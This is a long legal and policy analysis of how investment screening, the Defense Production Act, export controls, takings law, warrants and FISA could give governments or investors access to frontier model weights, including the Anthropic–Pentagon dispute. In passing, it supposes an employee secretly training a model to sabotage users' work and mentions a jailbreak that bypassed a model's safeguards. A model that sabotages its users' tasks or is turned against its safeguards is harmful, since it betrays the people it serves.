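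| What the fund gets | Can CFIUS review the deal? | Must the parties file now? | Would they have had to file under 4E091? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | Probably not | No | No |
| Shares and news of milestones | Probably not | No | No |
| Shares and an observer seat | Yes | No | Probably |
| Shares, an observer seat and technical briefings | Yes | No | Probably |

As a passive holder, the fund receives dividends and financial reports and votes its shares. This gives it neither control nor any of the three rights. The developer can also tell the fund when it finishes training a new model. FindLaw's *Material nonpublic technical information* reproduces an official example in which a company tells an investor that it has completed a prototype, without technical details. On those facts alone, the investor does not have access to protected technical information.

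With the observer seat, the fund's representative can attend board meetings and hear directors discuss unreleased models, security failures and plans to license the weights. That access lets CFIUS review the deal, but since November 2026 the parties have had no duty to file.

For a business like this one, technical information counts toward CFIUS jurisdiction only if somebody would need it to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. If weights are no longer a critical technology, technical briefings on how the developer trains its models may not count. The fund could then give up its observer seat, keep the briefings and perhaps put the deal beyond CFIUS's reach, even though the briefings might reveal more than the board meetings did.

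The parties would probably also have to file if a bank owned by the same state bought another 18 per cent, because the two stakes would total 26 per cent.

If CFIUS did review the deal, it could allow the fund to keep its shares on condition that the briefings stop and the observer leaves the room when directors discuss security or unreleased models. The fund would still profit if the developer did well.

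### Gulf state funds

Gulf states have invested in leading US developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, took part in OpenAI's 2024 funding round. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, describes Abu Dhabi as a part-owner of Anthropic and questions how this fits with the company's warnings about authoritarian governments.

The political objection to these investments is easier to establish than a security problem. There is no public evidence that a Gulf fund has received frontier weights in return for investing. But a government that owns shares in a developer may also want to host the developer's models or buy its services, and it can negotiate all three together.

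CFIUS keeps its filings confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether it reviewed a particular investment or what conditions it set. Investors from the United Arab Emirates made 24 filings in 2025, as many as those from Canada or France. Emirati investors therefore go through the process regularly, but the figure covers every industry and does not show how CFIUS treats their stakes in AI developers.

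### China's reversal of the Manus sale

China has forced the reversal of a completed AI acquisition. At the end of December 2025, Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as market research and coding for users. The company began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore a few months before the sale.

Chinese regulators opened an investigation in January 2026. In March the authorities stopped two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Liu (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta’s acquisition of Chinese-founded AI startup Manus* that by then Meta had integrated Manus into its internal systems and Manus executives had joined Meta.

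Beijing based its claim on where the technology was developed. Under Chinese law, intellectual property that domestic teams develop in China is a domestic asset wherever the parent company is registered, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. IBTimes UK reports that the development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, but The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the core team had moved to Singapore.

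A person familiar with Beijing's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mainly a warning. But *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that by June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. On 11 August, Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again.

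As part of its separation from Meta, Manus said it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the date of the acquisition, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It gave those users until 23 August to save their data and attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world".

Deleting users' data does not show what happened to the technology. For about five months, Meta could have copied the code, and its engineers could have learned how the product worked. Manus was known for its agent rather than for a frontier model of its own, so the deal probably involved no frontier weights. If it had involved them, the Chinese government would have had to rely on Meta's word that it had kept no copy. The government could put pressure on the founders by keeping them in the country, but it had no comparable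 hold over Meta's engineers.

### British and European rules

Britain's screening law is in some ways better suited to model weights. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires a buyer to get government approval before its share of certain companies in 17 sectors, including AI, passes 25 per cent. A deal that closes without this approval is void. The requirement applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, so the sale of a British AI developer to a domestic rival could require approval.

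The act requires buyers to report only some kinds of AI deals. When it took effect, its definition of AI covered systems that identify or track people, objects or events, along with advanced robotics and cyber security. A developer of general-purpose models might have argued that it fell outside all three.

Ministers can also review smaller stakes and purchases of assets, including intellectual property, for up to five years after the deal. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing. Because the power covers licences as well as sales, it could also stop a British developer from licensing its weights to a foreign customer.

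The European Union leaves the final decision on foreign investments to national governments. Its 2019 regulation set up a system for sharing information about these investments but did not require every country to screen them. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a revised regulation that requires screening in a list of sensitive sectors, including some AI. It also covers investors based in the EU but controlled from outside it. If a foreign company tried to buy Mistral, other member states and the European Commission could raise concerns, but France would decide.

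### What screening misses

CFIUS does not review purely domestic deals, such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI. It also would not review a US government stake in a company, such as the 5 per cent stake that OpenAI reportedly discussed in July 2026.

Passive investors can still have influence. A developer that expects to need another $20 billion next year has a reason to keep its largest investor happy, even if that investor has no formal rights. Once OpenAI and Anthropic list their shares, a state fund could also buy a small passive stake in either company without asking it.

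The bigger gap concerns customer and cloud contracts. A foreign company can hold a model's weights without buying shares in the developer, either by paying for an installation on its own computers or by hosting the model for the developer in its data centre. CFIUS generally has no transaction to review in either case, because nobody is investing in a US business. Microsoft's investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was outbound, and the two companies set security terms in a separate assurance agreement.

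Export control could have filled this gap, because 4E091 applied to the transfer of weights with or without an investment. Since the repeal, the rules that apply most directly to a foreign installation are those on chips. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, for example, unless only preapproved organizations are involved. But a customer that already has enough chips does not need a new shipment to receive a model. Sanctions and controls on military uses still apply, but they depend on who the customer is and what it plans to do.

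Foreign companies can also start new operations in the United States instead of buying existing businesses. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress worry about Chinese investments of this kind, which may fall outside CFIUS's authority. A foreign company that opened a laboratory in California and hired a developer's researchers one by one would gain much of the know-how behind the weights, possibly without acquiring a US business.

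### The cost of wider screening

The main argument against screening more deals is that frontier developers need enormous sums, which few investors besides state funds can provide. A developer that loses access to state funds may grow more slowly than its foreign rivals or depend more heavily on the large cloud companies, which already have copies of its models. Even a review that ends in approval can harm a developer that needs cash now, because it may be unable to wait four months.

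The Manus case shows another possible drawback of screening. Liu reported that analysts had warned that Chinese founders with international ambitions might start their companies abroad if Beijing annulled the deal. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, drew a different lesson from the outcome, telling CNBC that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Either way, founders and investors would have to consider politics before the product.

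American screening has so far been much milder than this argument suggests. CFIUS cleared 67 per cent of the deals it reviewed in 2025 within the first assessment or review period, not counting days when lapses in government funding paused its deadlines. Investors abandoned only seven deals because they could not agree with CFIUS on how to resolve its concerns. The Treasury is also testing a faster process for investors that file often. These figures cover all industries, not just AI, and exclude deals that investors never proposed because they expected trouble.

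The argument is strong against screening every foreign investment but much weaker against screening access, because a passive investor provides the same capital as one that receives technical briefings. CFIUS could require a filing whenever a foreign investor would get a board seat, an observer seat or confidential technical information at a frontier developer, whether or not the developer's weights are on the export list. Investors who wanted only a financial return could still invest without filing, while the others would have to explain why they needed the seat or the information.

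Such a rule would still not cover a foreign customer that receives a copy of the weights. To cover that case, a government would have to regulate the transfer itself, as 4E091 would have done. A narrower version could exempt installations that meet a security standard and require a licence for the rest. Developers would lose some sales, but this would not reduce the capital they could raise from passive investors.

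## US government powers to requisition a model or direct its developer

A government may want to use a developer's model itself, as well as keep it from foreign investors. In February 2026, the US Defense Department threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits on how the military could use it. The department never issued such an order, and there seems to be no public case of the US government taking a frontier model's weights by compulsion. It is uncertain whether the government could do so, because Congress wrote most of the relevant statutes with factories and raw materials in mind.

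### The Defense Production Act

The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Title I of the DPA contains two powers of very different strength. One lets the president put the government's orders ahead of a company's other contracts, and agencies use it regularly, including for software. A priority order to an AI developer would give the military first use of the developer's API when capacity is short, but would not transfer the weights.

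The president can also require a company to accept a contract he finds it capable of fulfilling, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government used allocation in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, found that presidents have barely used allocation since.

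Under the act, "materials" include products and related technical information. A government lawyer could argue that model weights qualify as either, and order a developer to accept a contract to deliver a copy. The government would pay for the copy, and the developer could not charge it more than other customers. Anyone who wilfully disobeys commits a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the prison term might deter its executives from disobeying.

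The government could also send the order to a cloud host, though this would be an aggressive use of the act. Title I applies to anyone capable of doing the work, and a host that operates Claude on its own machines can supply it without Anthropic's help. The act protects companies from damages when they obey an order, so the host might owe Anthropic nothing for breaking their contract.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and property, and take sworn testimony when needed to administer the act. President Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, their safety tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not require developers to hand over a copy of the weights, and President Trump revoked it in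 January 2025. The power to inspect property might support a supervised inspection of a model, but the government would struggle to argue that a permanent copy for military use was information it needed to administer the act.

Both titles were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress then extended them to 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026), and Trump signed the extension on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

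Congress has to extend the DPA again or let most of it lapse. It extended the act last year through the annual defence bill. The House passed this year's bill in July, but the Senate had not done so by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), the earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service's analysis, lists four sections with no end date. They include the legal basis for CFIUS and for voluntary agreements with industry. Trump used voluntary agreements in June 2026 to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. If the rest of the act lapsed, the government could still screen foreign investors but could no longer issue priority orders or allocate a developer's services.

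### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

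Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for these users, allowing them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. But they could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. Once it had supplied the model to the department or a main contractor, it could not alter the model, shut it down or see the prompts. Copies of the weights were therefore already running on systems outside Anthropic's control, though it is unclear whether any official could read or copy the files.

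The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract.

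The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, but that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time if it needed an exception. He considered this an operational risk. He also argued that Anthropic could change the model's behaviour or disable it during a war.

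Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human involvement, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do. He offered to help the department move its work to another supplier if it preferred one.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions.

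Rozenshtein pointed out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats Claude as a danger to national defence and the other as essential to it. The department did depend on Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that it was then the only AI model in the military's classified systems, and quoted a defence official who said "we need them and we need them now".

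Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determinations followed on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

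### Did anyone demand the weights?

No public statement by the government shows that it demanded the weights. In a post on 27 February, Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that the military needed "full access to Anthropic's models", in a statement that Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026) reproduced. The negotiations were about permitted uses, and the court described the DPA threat as a demand for services without the restrictions, though out of context either phrase could mean access to the files.

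Axios reported a more intrusive demand. A senior defence official said the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, which might have meant retraining Claude. Even then, Anthropic would have done the work and could have kept the weights.

The department had little reason to ask for another copy of the model. The version it was using already ran where Anthropic could not interfere with it, so the department lacked only permission. A copy of the current weights would not have given it the next model either, since Anthropic would still have to train that. It would have needed readable weights only to retrain Claude on its own, and it would then have needed engineers who could do this without making the model less useful.

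### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two procurement statutes. One defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other applies to "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

Judge Rita Lin heard the case under the first statute in California. She provisionally ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported. On 27 August, she granted the company summary judgment on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded the statute. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access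 to deployed models. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, which heard the challenge under the second statute, refused in April to suspend the designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). He had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute does not cover a supplier that openly and honestly enforces its limits on use, according to Formosa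 Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The department can therefore keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Katsas's reading seems very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could use this reading to exclude almost any of them. The disputed limits were also in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them on a deployed model. The department has a better argument about future versions, which Anthropic could train to refuse military tasks that the department thought it had paid for. Testing would catch some of these refusals before deployment, but perhaps not all.

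Neither case decided whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to cooperate.

### Can an order require something the company does not sell?

Rozenshtein thinks the government's power to compel a developer depends on whether it wants an existing product on new terms or a new product. If the Pentagon had ordered Claude without Anthropic's two contractual limits, it could have argued that the model and its weights were unchanged. The government's power to set conditions on allocated services supports this argument. Anthropic could have replied that the limits are part of the service and that it does not sell Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein considers the question open but thinks the wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

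An order to retrain Claude would have been harder to defend. Some agencies believe the DPA lets them order a company to make products it does not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. Federal regulations normally let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, but the Commerce Department can override this. The Supreme Court has also become more sceptical of claims that vague statutes give the president sweeping powers, and recently struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs on that basis.

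Apple faced a similar demand in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker statute than the DPA, so the case is of limited help to a developer. A developer might also argue that its training decisions are a form of speech and that the government cannot compel it to express values it rejects. Courts have not settled that question.

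A demand for the weights would also raise the issue of what the developer already sells. OpenAI has put o3 on a classified supercomputer, and Anthropic supplies Claude for military systems that Anthropic cannot reach. The government could argue that another installed copy is an ordinary product for either company. This argument would be much weaker against a developer that offers only an API. It would also be weak if the government wanted an unreleased model, or readable weights along with the training code. A developer that fears such an order therefore has a reason not to sell installed copies.

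According to Rozenshtein, a developer that received a Defense Production Act order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend it. This approach works reasonably well for an order to provide services, which the developer can stop providing if it wins. If the order were to hand over weights, the developer would need the court to act before delivery.

### The steel seizure case

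In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 that June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that his role as commander in chief did not give him that authority.

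The ruling would prevent a president from seizing model weights merely by declaring that national defence required it. It would not stop Congress from authorizing a seizure or the president from issuing an order that the DPA already allows, so a dispute over such an order would be about how far the DPA goes.

The DPA's history helps the developer argue that Congress deliberately gave up the requisition power. The original 1950 act had a separate title that let the president requisition property, and Congress allowed it to lapse in 1953. Congress would not have needed that title if the power to allocate materials already included the power to take them. This matters because, as Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurring opinion in the steel case, the president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

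The steel companies got their mills back after the ruling. A developer that won a similar case over its model weights could get a court order requiring the government to delete them, but could not verify that the government had done so.

### Powers outside the DPA

The government has other powers that could affect a model, but most of them let it stop transfers or pay for something it already uses, and do not help it obtain a copy.

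| Power | What it can compel | Whom it reaches | What the government pays | Could it deliver the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | Work on government orders before others | Suppliers, including cloud hosts | The usual price | Only if the supplier already sells copies |
| DPA allocation and compelled contracts | Acceptance of a contract, on conditions | Anyone able to perform it | The contract price | Possibly, but this is untested |
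| DPA information gathering | Reports, inspections and testimony | Anyone with information needed to administer the act | Nothing | Probably not |
| Emergency economic powers | A freeze on property, or control over its use | Property with a foreign interest | Usually nothing | Probably not from an American developer |
| Export controls | An end to certain transfers or access | Anyone who would share controlled technology with foreigners | Nothing | No |
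| Condemnation | Surrender of property | The property's owner | Just compensation | Only under a new statute |
| Patent and copyright use | Nothing, but the owner can claim only money | Owners of patents and copyrights | Reasonable compensation | No, but it may protect use of an existing copy |

The main emergency statute is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring an emergency over a foreign threat, the president can block or control dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Frontier developers have foreign shareholders, but owning shares in a company does not ordinarily give someone an interest in its files, including model weights. The president can confiscate property under the act only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part. The act would be more useful against a foreign company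 that held a copy of an American model on servers in the United States.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to the two models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to ensure compliance. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

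Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that could bypass Fable's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and said the technique found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

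The directive did not give the government a copy of either model. However, Anthropic's foreign employees may have lost access to the weights, which could have affected who was able to work on or protect them. The case also shows how quickly a government can act against a developer. Anthropic shut down both models within hours, although it disputed the evidence and had not received a detailed explanation.

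Condemnation, also called eminent domain, is the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and the weights of an unpublished model would probably qualify. But officials need a statute to condemn property, and the general federal statutes cover only real estate, so Congress would have to pass a new one for model weights.

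Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the government and its authorized contractors can use a patented invention or a copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner can sue for reasonable compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The statute does not entitle the government to obtain files it does not have. But if the government already had a copy on its systems and kept using it after its licence ended, the developer might be able to claim only money.

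It is unclear how well section 1498 fits model weights. Copyright protects works by human authors, and a court might decide that numbers produced by an automated training process do not qualify. The section does not cover trade secrets. A developer could still sue for breach of contract or claim that the government had taken its property.

### What a court would pay

Just compensation is normally the market value of what the owner has lost, regardless of how much the government benefits, so a developer could not claim more for a model that was essential in a war. The cost of training is also a poor guide to market value, because a model that cost $1 billion to train may be worth much less a year later if a competitor has released a better one.

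The loss depends mainly on whether the developer can keep selling the model. Suppose the developer expects the model to earn $4 billion in profit, spread evenly over two years, including $150 million from government sales.

- If the government takes one copy for its own use, the developer loses the $150 million.
- If the government takes sole control for six months, the developer loses about $1 billion, plus the profit from any customers who do not come back.
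- If the government takes a copy and it leaks, the developer could lose most of the $4 billion.

The developer would also want payment for the added risk of a leak. If the government's copy has a 3 per cent chance of leaking at the start of the two years, and a leak would destroy all the profit, the expected loss is $120 million. A court might refuse to award compensation for a loss that has not happened. The developer could then receive $150 million for a transfer that it reasonably valued at about $270 million. If a leak happened later, the developer would have to bring a new claim and might have trouble proving where the files came from.

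Some precedent supports compensating owners for more than physical property. The US Army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, and in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949) the Supreme Court held that the owner could claim for the loss of its customers as well as for the use of the plant. A developer that lost control of its model for six months would have a similar claim.

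These payments would compensate shareholders. They would do nothing for the public if the government's copy leaked and criminals used it.

### Government custody and the White House accord

Some proposals would give the government a much clearer role than the DPA does. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to develop AGI. Such a programme could train its own models, license existing ones or take over a developer, and the choice would strongly affect who holds the weights.

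Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, introduced a more specific bill in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and provide their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would also have to give Congress options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill would settle most of the legal doubts about compelled delivery because it names model weights.

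The main argument for government custody is security. A private company may be unable to protect its weights from the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, while the government already runs classified networks and can vet staff more thoroughly. But unless the developer gives up its own copy, government custody adds another party that holds the weights, and a developer without a copy could no longer sell the model. The government can also usually test a model without having its own copy.

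Custody would also remove a check on how the government uses a model. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could at least refuse to supply new versions. A government with the weights, the training methods and its own engineers would not need the developer's cooperation. Supporters of the Pentagon's position may welcome this, because elected officials, unlike companies, answer to voters. Even so, it seems unwise to give any agency that much control before Congress has decided what the agency may do with the model.

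In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of the three commitments requires a company to give the government a copy of its weights.

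## Search orders, surveillance orders and foreign data-access laws

Police and intelligence agencies can order a company to hand over data for an investigation. Unlike orders under the Defense Production Act, these orders aren't meant to give the government a model for its own work. Lawmakers designed these powers mainly for papers, phone calls and customer accounts. Whether they cover a weights file depends on how the file fits legal terms such as "evidence" and "communication".

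### Search warrants

A US search warrant can cover a weights file. Under federal rules, information counts as property that officers may seize, and they may copy electronic files instead of taking the machines. Investigators must first persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime, and must describe what they are looking for.

Investigators would find it harder to show that the weights are evidence. If a customer used a chatbot to plan a fraud, they need the conversation rather than the model. They might need the weights if someone had stolen them, or if they suspected an employee of secretly training a model to sabotage its users' work. Even then, an expert could often examine the model on the developer's servers.

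If investigators copy the weights, their agency becomes a holder. The owner can ask a court to order the copy's return, but the law on how long investigators may keep copied files is unsettled. In 2003, US Army investigators with a warrant copied an accountant's hard drives. They kept all the files, including those outside the warrant, and investigators searched them again in 2006 with a new warrant. In *United States v. Ganias* (2016), an appeals court allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether they should have deleted the files outside the first warrant.

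### Files stored with a cloud company

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs what online services must give investigators about their customers. Investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of communications, but only a subpoena for basic account details.

Weights on a rented server may count as the contents of a communication. The act covers files that a customer sends to a public storage or computing service, such as weights that a developer uploads. It also covers files that the service creates by processing what the customer sent, which arguably include weights that a developer trains on the service's machines.

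But this part of the act does not apply if the host may read the files for any purpose beyond storage and processing. That might exclude Amazon Bedrock, because Amazon runs the models there and sells access to them. Prosecutors could then argue that the weights are part of Amazon's own business records and demand them with a grand jury subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. A developer may therefore be better off if the act covers its weights. The act also generally forbids a host from giving a customer's communications to a foreign government.

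A US warrant can reach data that a provider stores abroad. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails it kept in Dublin, and an appeals court ruled in its favour three years later. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. If the Stored Communications Act covers a developer's weights, a warrant served on Google in the United States would reach a copy that Google holds in Belgium.

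The CLOUD Act also lets countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia, send orders directly to American providers. These orders must concern serious crime and may not target Americans or American companies. Britain therefore could not use its agreement to demand an American developer's weights.

### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect foreign intelligence with the help of American companies. Under the process described in the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit their procedures to a special court, which can approve them for up to a year. Agencies can then direct providers to help them collect information from foreigners abroad, without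 a separate court order for each target. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article by the online community anoni.net.

Until April 2024 the law covered phone companies, email services, cloud companies and other communications providers with access to people's messages. Congress then added any other service provider with access to equipment that people use, or may use, to send or store communications. It exempted homes, community facilities, restaurants, and hotels and other public accommodation. Goitein (2026), a critic of the change, told Congress that the government could now compel help from "a dizzying range" of organizations. The large cloud companies were already covered, so the change matters most for model weights held at smaller hosts. A company that only rents out space and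 power for a developer's own servers might now have to help.

The limits on whom agencies may target protect American developers much better than the definition of a provider does. Section 702 forbids agencies to target Americans, and FISA treats a company incorporated in the United States as American. Agencies also may not target a foreigner abroad as a way of targeting a particular person in the United States. For example, they could not target a French engineer at Anthropic's London office to get Anthropic's weights.

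A foreign developer that keeps unpublished weights on an American cloud has less protection. An agency would have to argue that the weights were foreign intelligence, which would be easier if the developer worked for its country's military. It would also have to argue that a law about communications allowed it to collect a stored file. No published ruling seems to settle that point.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing directives bind providers until they expire. Providers can challenge a directive in the FISA court, which can hold them in contempt if they disobey. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided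 whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill. One proposal would narrow the definition of a provider again.

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target. They will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which would be difficult if the target were an ordinary private developer.

### How much help a court can demand

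An order for encrypted weights is of little use without the key. The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers. Courts cannot use it in place of a warrant, but they can use it to make someone help carry out a warrant already issued. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used the Act to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers that suspects dialled. The court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was and whether the FBI needed its help.

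Two later disputes tested how much help the government can compel. Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 a court ordered it to let the FBI record data about one account, almost certainly Edward Snowden's. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data himself, but the government wanted it in real time. In July the government obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for the keys that protected every user's traffic.

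Levison first delivered the keys on paper, in type too small to read. The judge fined Lavabit $5,000 a day until it supplied a usable copy. Levison gave up the keys after two days and closed the service. In 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalty because Lavabit had not raised its main arguments in time. The court did not decide whether the government, when investigating one customer, may demand a key that exposes all of them.

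Apple's dispute with the FBI concerned an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of December 2015. The FBI had a warrant to search the phone but did not know the passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple, under the All Writs Act, to write software that would let the FBI guess passcodes without the phone erasing its data. The order allowed Apple to do the work on its own premises and give the FBI remote access to the phone.

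Apple refused, arguing that Congress had never given courts the power to make a company weaken its own product. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The day before the hearing, the government asked for a delay. It then got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on the order.

The Lavabit case is the closer precedent for a demand for weights, because Lavabit had to hand over a secret of its own that affected all its customers. Apple's argument could help a developer resist an order to retrain a model, but it would be much weaker against an order to copy the weights, because copying an existing file takes little work. Against a copying order, the developer would do better to argue that investigators don't need the weights.

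### An order served on the cloud host

Suppose prosecutors suspect that an employee has sabotaged a model, and they want its weights, which the developer stores with a cloud host. They could serve a warrant on either company, and the developer might never hear about an order served on the host.

1. Prosecutors apply for the warrant without telling the developer, as is normal for search warrants.
2. They can also ask the judge to forbid the host to tell its customer. The judge must have reason to believe that a warning would cause harm, such as the destruction of evidence.
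3. The host decides whether to comply or go to court. A contract that requires it to warn the developer cannot override the judge's order.
4. If the host complies, it copies the files for the investigators.
5. The developer may learn about the copy when the secrecy order ends, or if prosecutors use the weights as evidence.

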